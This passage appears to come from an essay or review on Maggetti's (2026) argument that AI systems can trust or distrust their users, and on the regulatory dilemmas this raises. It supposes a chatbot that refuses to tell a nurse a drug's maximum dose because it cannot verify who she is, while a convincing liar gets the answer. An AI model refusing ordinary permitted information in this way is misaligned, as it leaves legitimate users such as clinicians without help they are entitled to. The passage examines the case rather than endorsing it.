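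These writers all discuss whether people should trust machines, but Maggetti (2026) argues in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* that trust can run in both directions. Maggetti holds that AI systems can exercise a form of agency, so they can trust or distrust their users, and that this leaves regulators with unresolved dilemmas. Many philosophers would object that only something with a will of its own can trust anyone. Even if they are right, the practical difficulty remains. A chatbot might refuse to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a drug because nothing in her message shows that she is a nurse, yet give the same information to a thief who lies well.

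A regulator could require such systems to answer everyone, which would help the thief, or to check who is asking, which would help the nurse. But checking would require her name, employer and perhaps professional registration, the kind of personal data that privacy law tries to stop companies from collecting without good reason.
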